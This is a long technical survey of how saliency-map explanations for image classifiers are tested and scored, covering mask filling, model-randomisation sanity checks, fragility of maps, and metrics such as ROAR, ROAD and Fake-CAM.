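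In 2018, Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues proposed using inpainting to fill the masked region with plausible content from a generative model. The result looks more like a photograph, but the generator may restore the evidence the mask was meant to remove. If the mask hides a boat's hull and leaves the sail visible, the generator may well add a new hull. Replacing a whole boat with water adds evidence for a classifier that recognises boats by water. The measured score therefore depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

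Another option is to train the classifier on masked images so that they become familiar, but this again changes the model under study.

No way of filling a masked region is neutral, so it is useful to repeat the test with several. Fong and Vedaldi optimised masks using blur, simplified their outlines, and applied them to 5,000 images, filling the masked regions with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly with all three, so it is unlikely that the masks worked mainly because of a quirk of the blur.

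### SEAMS and recent mask optimisation

In July 2026, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced SEAMS, a new version of the preservation game. It can preserve any differentiable output $g$ of a model, such as a class probability or the internal vector that summarises the image. Its objective is

$$\min_{m,\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\big\lVert g\big(T(\tilde x)\big)-g(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]+\lambda\alpha$$

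The first term compares the output for the masked image $\tilde x$ with the original output, after random crops, rotations and colour changes $T$. The second penalises $\alpha$, an upper limit on the mask's average value, which the optimiser adjusts along with the mask. Penalising $\alpha$ brings back the trade-off between area and score that extremal perturbations had removed. Trędowicz and colleagues keep $\lambda$ at 2 for every model. For a class probability, the squared error cannot exceed 1, so an $\alpha$ of 0.25 adds a penalty of 0.5, half the largest possible error.

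SEAMS fills the removed area with a mixture of two versions of the same photograph. One is heavily blurred, and the other is distorted and recoloured differently at every step. The distorted version has weight $\alpha$, so if $\alpha$ is 0.1, a fully removed pixel is 10 per cent distorted version and 90 per cent blur. The distorted version is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring.

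The researchers tested SEAMS on several vision transformers and on ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks. In their main comparison, they kept the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels and estimated the rest from neighbouring pixels, with some added noise. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the mean class probability was 74.2 per cent for SEAMS, 56.4 for the next best method, 51.0 for integrated gradients and 23.7 for extremal perturbations. Results were similar on a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16.

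SEAMS's lead depends on the test. Integrated gradients did better on ViT-B/16 when scores were averaged over the range from 10 to 90 per cent of pixels, with 83.1 against 80.2 for SEAMS. SEAMS also fell behind several methods when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, which fits its objective. In photographs of many strawberries, for example, it often marked only one or a few, so removing those leaves the rest as evidence for the classifier.

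A high score on the main test need not mean that a method has found the important region, because the filling procedure can reconstruct much of the photograph from evenly scattered pixels. On a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, keeping a random 10 per cent of the pixels gave a class probability of 51.6 per cent, against 58.8 per cent for SEAMS.

The filling also affects whether the selected pixels are sufficient. For ten images, the average class probability was 93.4 per cent when the removed area was blurred but 68.2 per cent when it was grey. For an image of a spaniel, the probability fell from 93.2 to 34.1 per cent. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the selected pixels as sufficient only together with the filling used during optimisation.

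Within one model, the masks were fairly stable, with repeated runs for the same class probability overlapping by about 0.6 (the shared area divided by the combined area). Masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny overlapped by only 0.13, so random variation in the optimisation does not explain most of the difference between the two models. In the main comparison, SEAMS took 49 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with about one second for integrated gradients. Reducing the optimisation from 500 to 50 steps cut this to about five seconds and, on a sample of 100 images, raised the class probability with 10 per cent of pixels kept from 73.1 to 79.6 per cent. The researchers attribute the lower score of the longer runs to their sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels than the test keeps.

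## Tests of whether maps depend on the model, 2017–2024

Masking tests change the image, but heatmaps can also be tested by changing the network. If a heatmap explains what a classifier has learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of whether saliency maps depend on the model. They argued that judging maps by eye favours methods that trace outlines. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, produced output that looked strikingly similar to guided backpropagation maps of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet.

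### Random weights and random labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, computed a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They then randomised the next layer down too, and so on until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. Randomising each layer on its own, with the rest left intact, gave similar results. They also tested small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

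"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) measured the similarity of two maps by the rank correlation of their pixel values, with and without absolute values. For ImageNet photographs, it also compared edge directions and used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps. Unrelated noise maps score close to zero on all these measures.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted them as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change at any step. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug in the code that kept both kinds of map identical for the early layers, so the complete lack of change was partly an error. The failure still holds, because in their own tests guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16,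 although the network's output changed.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the verdict suggests, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as guided backpropagation's maps did.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of one photograph, the bird remained recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the maps still resembled the originals when compared by rank correlation of absolute values. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

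This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels of a digit have brightnesses of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and randomisation changes their gradients from (3, −2, 5, −4) to (−2, 3, 1, 6). Gradient times input then changes from (3, −2, 0, 0) to (−2, 3, 0, 0). The rank correlation between these two maps is −1, but it rises to 0.78 if absolute values are used. The dark pixels stay at zero whatever the network computes, so a map of absolute values shows the digit both before and after randomisation.

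For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorise them. The networks reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero, and the integrated gradients maps again changed in sign but kept their shape.

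### Why some maps hardly depend on the class

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation partly redraws the photograph. They began with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Let $y$ be a patch of the image, $w^{(i)}$ the $i$-th of $N$ filters, and $v_i$ the weight from that filter's output at this patch to the class score. Guided backpropagation keeps only filters that respond to the patch and have a positive class weight. With many filters, their average approaches

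$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)\,w^{(i)}\,\mathbf 1\big[w^{(i)\top}y>0\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\big]\;\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w^{\top}y>0]\big]\;\propto\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Random filters that respond to a patch have a positive component in its direction, and their other components cancel when averaged, so the average points in the direction of the patch. The class weights contribute only a constant factor.

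For example, suppose a two-pixel patch is (2, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with a class weight of 1 and once with −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to the patch. In the plain gradient, their positive and negative copies cancel to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the negative copies and returns (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch itself. It would return the same result for a second class with the signs of all the class weights reversed.

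The deconvnet ignores whether a filter responded, so in this example it sums all four filters and gets (0, 0). Nie and colleagues found that it, too, redraws the image when the network has max-pooling, because the pooling switches record where the filters responded.

Small filters also matter, because averaging recovers a patch of 27 numbers far more easily than a whole photograph. A random convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

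Training changes the map but does little to make it depend on the class. Trained filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the map of a trained VGG-16 loses much of the background. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected ones, the map looked almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more with plain gradients than with guided backpropagation or the deconvnet.

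They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation map barely changed. The change in the gradient map is weaker evidence that gradients depend on the class, because gradient maps can also change greatly when the label stays the same.

Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in methods that pass back only positive relevance, including a common version of LRP. At each layer, these methods multiply the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices provably approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

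Take the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose every layer uses it. "Boat" starts with relevance (1, 0) and "aeroplane" with (0, 1). After one layer they have (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), which are still distinct. After five layers they have (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). The conservation rule holds throughout, since each pair adds up to 1, but the class has almost disappeared from the map.

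To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random relevance vectors back from the top of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and compared their directions on the way down. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99. One exception was the basic LRP rule, because in such networks it amounts to gradient times input. Two methods called LRP can behave quite differently. The other was DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they removed the mixing, its vectors converged too.

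Some versions of LRP apply the basic rule to the fully connected layers and the positive rule to the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, changing the class being explained can then brighten or dim whole areas of the map but cannot change the details within them.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the standard datasets show a single class per image, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They accept that ignoring the class may be harmless in some uses, such as scans for Alzheimer's disease, where low-level features predict the disease and the image contains little evidence against it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticizes such theories for explaining known failures without predicting new ones. It proposes that these maps show the input information a network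 uses rather than a score for each pixel, and notes that they have helped to find spurious correlations.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so if a random network responds to the digit, its map will mark the same strokes as the correct map of a trained network. The two maps are then similar because of the images, regardless of the method. ImageNet photographs, with one object near the centre, may have the same effect.

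They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, they pasted together small ImageNet pictures from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from the first group determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps marked the espresso, while those of a random network marked both pictures. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference.

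These examples, which Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they do not show that it depends on the class. The examples compare different networks, and a network trained on the pairs may have learned filters that ignore baboons. According to Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation would reveal those filters whichever class it was explaining. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that if both methods pass, the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

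Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly when the weights are random. But in a test that covered image regions with blur, they clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Some of them had also helped to develop LRP, but one can check their main argument from the definition of SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a comparison of their means by a comparison of their patterns. The factor for the patterns is

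$$\frac{\kappa+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{\kappa+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this factor shrinks to almost nothing. A map of random dots therefore gets a nearly perfect score for responding to the weights. Gradient maps are speckled, so part of their good score may come from the speckle. The smooth Grad-CAM maps have the opposite problem.

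Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when a model's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake, no classifier on top of them can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, lakes and grass stayed dark in the LRP maps. ResNet-34 has shortcuts that carry activations around each block of layers, and randomising a late convolutional layer left its 1,000 logits clearly correlated with the original ones. A large change in the map would therefore have been misleading.

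This undermines any ranking of methods by how much their maps change. The methods that failed are still suspect, because Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class and a random one without randomizing the network's weights. Methods that lose information about the class gave almost identical maps, with SSIM very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Noise can exaggerate the difference between two maps, but it cannot make them nearly identical.

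Good scores on other measures do not show that guided backpropagation's maps depend on the model. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found that on VGG-16 it beat integrated gradients on measures of both faithfulness and localisation when they applied it at a well-chosen early layer. But random maps also beat integrated gradients on one of the faithfulness measures.

In 2024, Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests. The first averages each map over noisy copies of the photograph before comparing it, which reduces the influence of speckle. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much the map's entropy, a measure of disorder, rises, instead of using a similarity measure. A map of pure noise no longer scores well, because it is equally disordered before and after. However, entropy can also rise when the original map was orderly but wrong.

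Passing the test shows only that a map responds to the weights, on the tested images and by the chosen measure, not that it marks the pixels that matter. A method that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass the original test without explaining anything. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless reads the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its salient regions are "indeed what the model sees". A failure is more informative, provided that the model's output changed substantially while the map did not.

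### Different maps for the same prediction

A map can also change when the prediction does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this by adding a constant to the input data, a routine step in preparing images. A network can compensate for such a shift by adjusting the biases in its first layer. For a shift of $m$, a filter that computed $w^{\top}x+b$ now computes

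$$w^{\top}(x+m)+(b-w^{\top}m)=w^{\top}x+b$$

Every later activation and the gradient stay the same, but gradient times input changes because it now multiplies the gradient by $x+m$.

The earlier classifier recognised a black hull against a white sky, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. If the data instead store black as −1 and white as 0, and the network adds the 1 back, the score for the same photograph doesn't change. But a baseline of zeros now means white, so integrated gradients moves all the credit from the sky to the hull. Shifting the baseline along with the data restores the original map, so the failure comes from treating zero as an absence of input whatever colour it represents. Kindermans and colleagues require a method to respond to such transformations in the same way as the model, a condition they call input invariance.

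In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the maps moved to regions that looked irrelevant. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), their examples include plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Ghorbani and his colleagues stress that this does not mean the methods are broken, since the network's own behaviour may differ between the two images. A gradient map, for example, can be the correct derivative for both images even if the two maps differ.

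An attacker can also manipulate saliency maps by changing the model. In 2019, Juyeon Heo and colleagues retrained image classifiers with an added penalty on their saliency maps. This radically changed the maps, including those from Grad-CAM and LRP, while accuracy stayed close to its original level. In the same year, Tom Viering and colleagues altered Grad-CAM maps by making small changes to a network's architecture. Someone who supplies a classifier could therefore make its heatmaps look reassuring, and users could not detect this by checking its accuracy.

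### The role of curvature

Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues explained in 2019 why tiny changes to an image can have such large effects on a map. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface is strongly curved, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the score. For a small step $\delta$, the two effects are approximately

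$$S_c(x+\delta)-S_c(x)\approx\nabla S_c(x)^{\top}\delta,\qquad \nabla S_c(x+\delta)-\nabla S_c(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A step perpendicular to the gradient leaves the score almost unchanged, but $H\delta$ can still be large.

For the score $S=x_1+100x_2^2$, the gradient at $x_2=0$ is (1, 0). Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 raises the score by only 0.01 but changes the gradient to (1, 2). The second pixel goes from irrelevant to most important in the map.

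In a ReLU network the gradient changes abruptly, so Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth function when computing the map. The resulting map is harder to manipulate, but it describes a slightly different network. Training the classifier to have a less curved surface also makes its maps harder to manipulate.

### Training for stable maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested this second approach. They derived a bound for a model with a single layer, $f(x)=H(w^{\top}x)$, where $H$ is now a smooth activation function. Its gradient is $H'(w^{\top}x)\,w$, so for two nearby images $x$ and $x'$

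$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

Lower curvature or smaller weights therefore make the gradient steadier. But the model is too simple to explain the failures that Ghorbani and colleagues found. Its gradient always points along $w$ and changes only in length or sign, so a map of its absolute values, rescaled for display, would never change.

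Bhusal and colleagues ran their experiments on real networks. In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the error, and the network learns from the altered image. This makes predictions steadier but does not directly constrain the gradient. They therefore also added a block after the network's first stage. The block blurs the feature maps from that stage, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original maps.

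They measured sparsity by the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels carry most of the map. Output instability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, and lower values are better. The results for plain gradient maps are averages over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly (ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet):

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Output instability |
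|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

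Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, by SSIM, more stable when the researchers added noise to the images. Smoothing further improved this stability. But ordinary training had the lowest output instability on all three datasets, including with integrated gradients. Smoothing recovered only part of the output stability lost through adversarial training.

The two kinds of stability may disagree because the second is calculated by dividing by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits respond less to small changes in the input, which makes the result larger even if the map has become steadier.

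On ImageNette, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points when adversarial training and smoothing were combined. Participants in a 65-person study rated the smoothed maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. But those maps explain a different, less accurate classifier, so they don't help someone who needs to understand the original one.

### Stability depends on the method and the measure

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that it makes no sense to call a model's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. They trained only the final layers in the first phase and unfroze earlier layers in the second. They compared each network's maps from the two phases on 2,430 test images that every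 network had classified correctly after both phases.

Their main measure was the overlap of the two highlighted regions (shared area over combined area). They also reported the correlation between the maps' values:

| Network | LayerCAM overlap | Grad-CAM++ overlap | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
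| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability claims should be based on several methods or explicitly limited to one, and they want regulatory submissions to name the method used.

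"Stability" has an unusual meaning here because the networks changed between the two phases. Low overlap between maps is not necessarily a defect, since it may accurately reflect those changes. Two methods from the same family are a narrow basis for a general claim, although a single reversal is enough to show that the ranking can depend on the method.

In this experiment, the choice of measure changed the ranking of the networks more than the choice of method did. With either method, ranking by correlation instead of overlap completely reverses the order, and ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap but the highest correlation.

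## How saliency maps are scored, 2018–2026

Randomisation tests cannot show whether a map marks the pixels that matter, so researchers also compare methods with numerical scores. Six are common:

| Score | Better if | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | low | Is the highlighted region enough to keep the prediction? |
| Average increase | high | How often does hiding the rest raise the class probability? |
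| Deletion | low | How quickly does the prediction fail without the highlighted pixels? |
| Insertion | high | How quickly do the highlighted pixels restore the prediction? |
| Pointing game | high | Is the brightest point on the labelled object? |
| Box overlap | high | Does the bright region match the object's box? |

The pointing game and box overlap measure localisation, while the other four scores aim at faithfulness.

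### From one image to a score

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced average drop and average increase in the paper that proposed Grad-CAM++. Both scores use the masked image, in which the bright regions of the map stay visible and the rest goes dark. If the class probability is $y_n$ for the whole image $n$ and $o_n$ for its masked version, then over $N$ images

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,y_n-o_n)}{y_n},\qquad \mathrm{AI}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[o_n>y_n]$$

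*Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) gives an example in which the probability falls from 0.8756 to 0.7442, a drop of 0.1314/0.8756, or 15.0 per cent. If the probability for a second image rose from 0.40 to 0.60, its drop would count as zero, and the two images together would have an average drop of 7.5 per cent and an average increase of 50 per cent.

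Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores with RISE. Both use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. For deletion, a program replaces the pixels with a constant value, starting with the brightest in the map, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve. If removing an image a quarter at a time takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.24. A worse ranking might take it from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, with an area of 0.69. For insertion, the program starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order.

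According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards maps that sharply highlight a small region, while insertion rewards more spread-out maps, because secondary evidence also raises the probability. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph. This recommendation favours the paper's own method, which did best on deletion, while RISE did best on insertion.

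The pointing game gives the share of maps whose highest point falls on the labelled object. Box overlap is the area shared by the labelled box and a box drawn around the map's brightest region, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Like any measure of localisation, both penalise a faithful map if the classifier relies on the background.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing pixels from images can lower a classifier's accuracy simply because it was not trained on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent, so most of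 the fall came from the first model's lack of training on such images.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore uses new networks trained on the altered images. They compute a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the mean colour. They then train five networks from random weights and average their accuracy on the altered test images. A better map should make accuracy fall further.

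Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

They then applied ROAR to ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). As controls they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. With 90 per cent of pixels removed, the accuracies in per cent were:

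| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

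At this level, removing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level, but in their own figures, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10 per cent of pixels were removed.

The poor results also depend on the sign of the values, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels with strongly negative gradients among the least important. When they squared the values first, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, all three methods did slightly better than random. The maps of Simonyan and colleagues use absolute values, so the gradient row in the table does not apply to them.

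SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If four copies give a pixel the gradients 3, −3, 2 and −2, ordinary SmoothGrad gives it 0, while both variants give it 6.5. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, with accuracies of 83.14 per cent on Food 101 and 65.02 per cent on Birdsnap after 90 per cent of pixels were removed.

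A common objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

The reply is more convincing when accuracy falls than when it doesn't. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, and a map correctly marks the tag. A network retrained without the tags could learn the shape of a horse instead. Its accuracy would barely fall, so the map would score poorly on ROAR despite being faithful. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the images have lost, which can differ from how much the original network relied on the removed pixels.

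### What the shape of a mask gives away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. A network retrained on images with constant-coloured holes can learn the class from the shape of the holes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which show where pixels are missing but not the colour of any pixel. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

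They describe this leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the altered image $x'$,

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. ROAR is meant to measure $I(x';C\mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixels, but the result also includes $I(M;C)$, the information in the mask's shape. The last term cancels this leak only if the mask can't be recovered from the altered image.

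Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and each is equally likely. A perfect map marks the object, and removing the object leaves a grey hole on the same side. The remaining pixels contain no information about the class, but the mask contains 1 bit. Nothing is subtracted because the mask can be recovered from the image, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The retrained network can then be right every time, which gives the perfect map the worst possible score. If the filling were undetectable, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

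Their own test, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore makes the filled-in pixels harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the averages.

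Rong and colleagues ranked eight variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. With constant filling and retraining, the rankings from the two orders did not agree (rank correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made much less difference with the new filling. The correlations between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 and 0.09 to 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders.

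ROAD therefore skips retraining. Scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. The score also applies to the original network, which removes the main objection to ROAR. But agreement between two versions of a test does not prove that either is right. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours can also restore much of a photograph, as it did in the SEAMS experiments.

Both tests also favour smooth maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which found that blurring a map can improve its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found the same effect on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better in ROAR than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps removed the difference.

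One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are highly correlated (0.89 on CIFAR-10), so a network can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. This may also partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels.

### Fake-CAM

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a map that explains nothing in order to test the scores. Their Fake-CAM has the value 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. It is the same for every image, class and network. They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with these results for VGG-16 in per cent:

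| Method | Average drop | Average increase | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM has an almost perfect average drop because its masked image is nearly the whole photograph, and the score does not penalise a map for keeping too much. Its average increase is high because darkening one corner raises the probability slightly almost as often as it lowers it, and average increase counts every rise equally, however small. A later score, average gain, measures the size of the rise.

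Fake-CAM beat the real methods on average drop for all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. They report the same for average increase, but in their results Score-CAM scored higher for ResNet-101 (47.93 against 43.98) and ResNeXt-101.

The deletion metric clearly identifies Fake-CAM as a poor explanation. The insertion metric does so less reliably, since Fake-CAM scored higher than Grad-CAM on VGG-16. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same value, so the order in which they are deleted or inserted must depend on how the program breaks ties.

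Uninformative maps can also score well on localisation. In Torres Figueroa's results for two vision transformers, Fake-CAM came first on five of seven localisation measures, ahead of ten or more real methods. The box around a uniform map covers the whole image, so it overlaps well with the large, central objects typical of ImageNet. Fake-CAM also scored 99.8 per cent on the pointing game, presumably because its map is equally bright almost everywhere, so some of its brightest points fall on the object.

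Poppi and colleagues responded with a combined score, ADCC (average drop, coherency and complexity). Coherency is the correlation between a map and a second map computed from the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is in effect the map's average brightness, so a map that keeps everything has a complexity of 1. With all three parts written as fractions, ADCC is the harmonic mean

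$$\mathrm{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its parts is. One of those parts is 1 minus complexity, and Fake-CAM's complexity is almost exactly 1, so its ADCC is 0.01 per cent. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM scores 53.52 per cent and Score-CAM 81.66 per cent.

ADCC can still give an uninformative map a high score. A bright patch fixed in the centre of every image would have perfect coherency because it never changes. With a complexity of 25 per cent, and even with an average drop of 50 per cent, its ADCC would be 69.2, well above Grad-CAM's. Giving the three parts equal weight also has no deeper justification, and ADCC penalises high complexity even when the classifier uses the whole scene and the map should show that.

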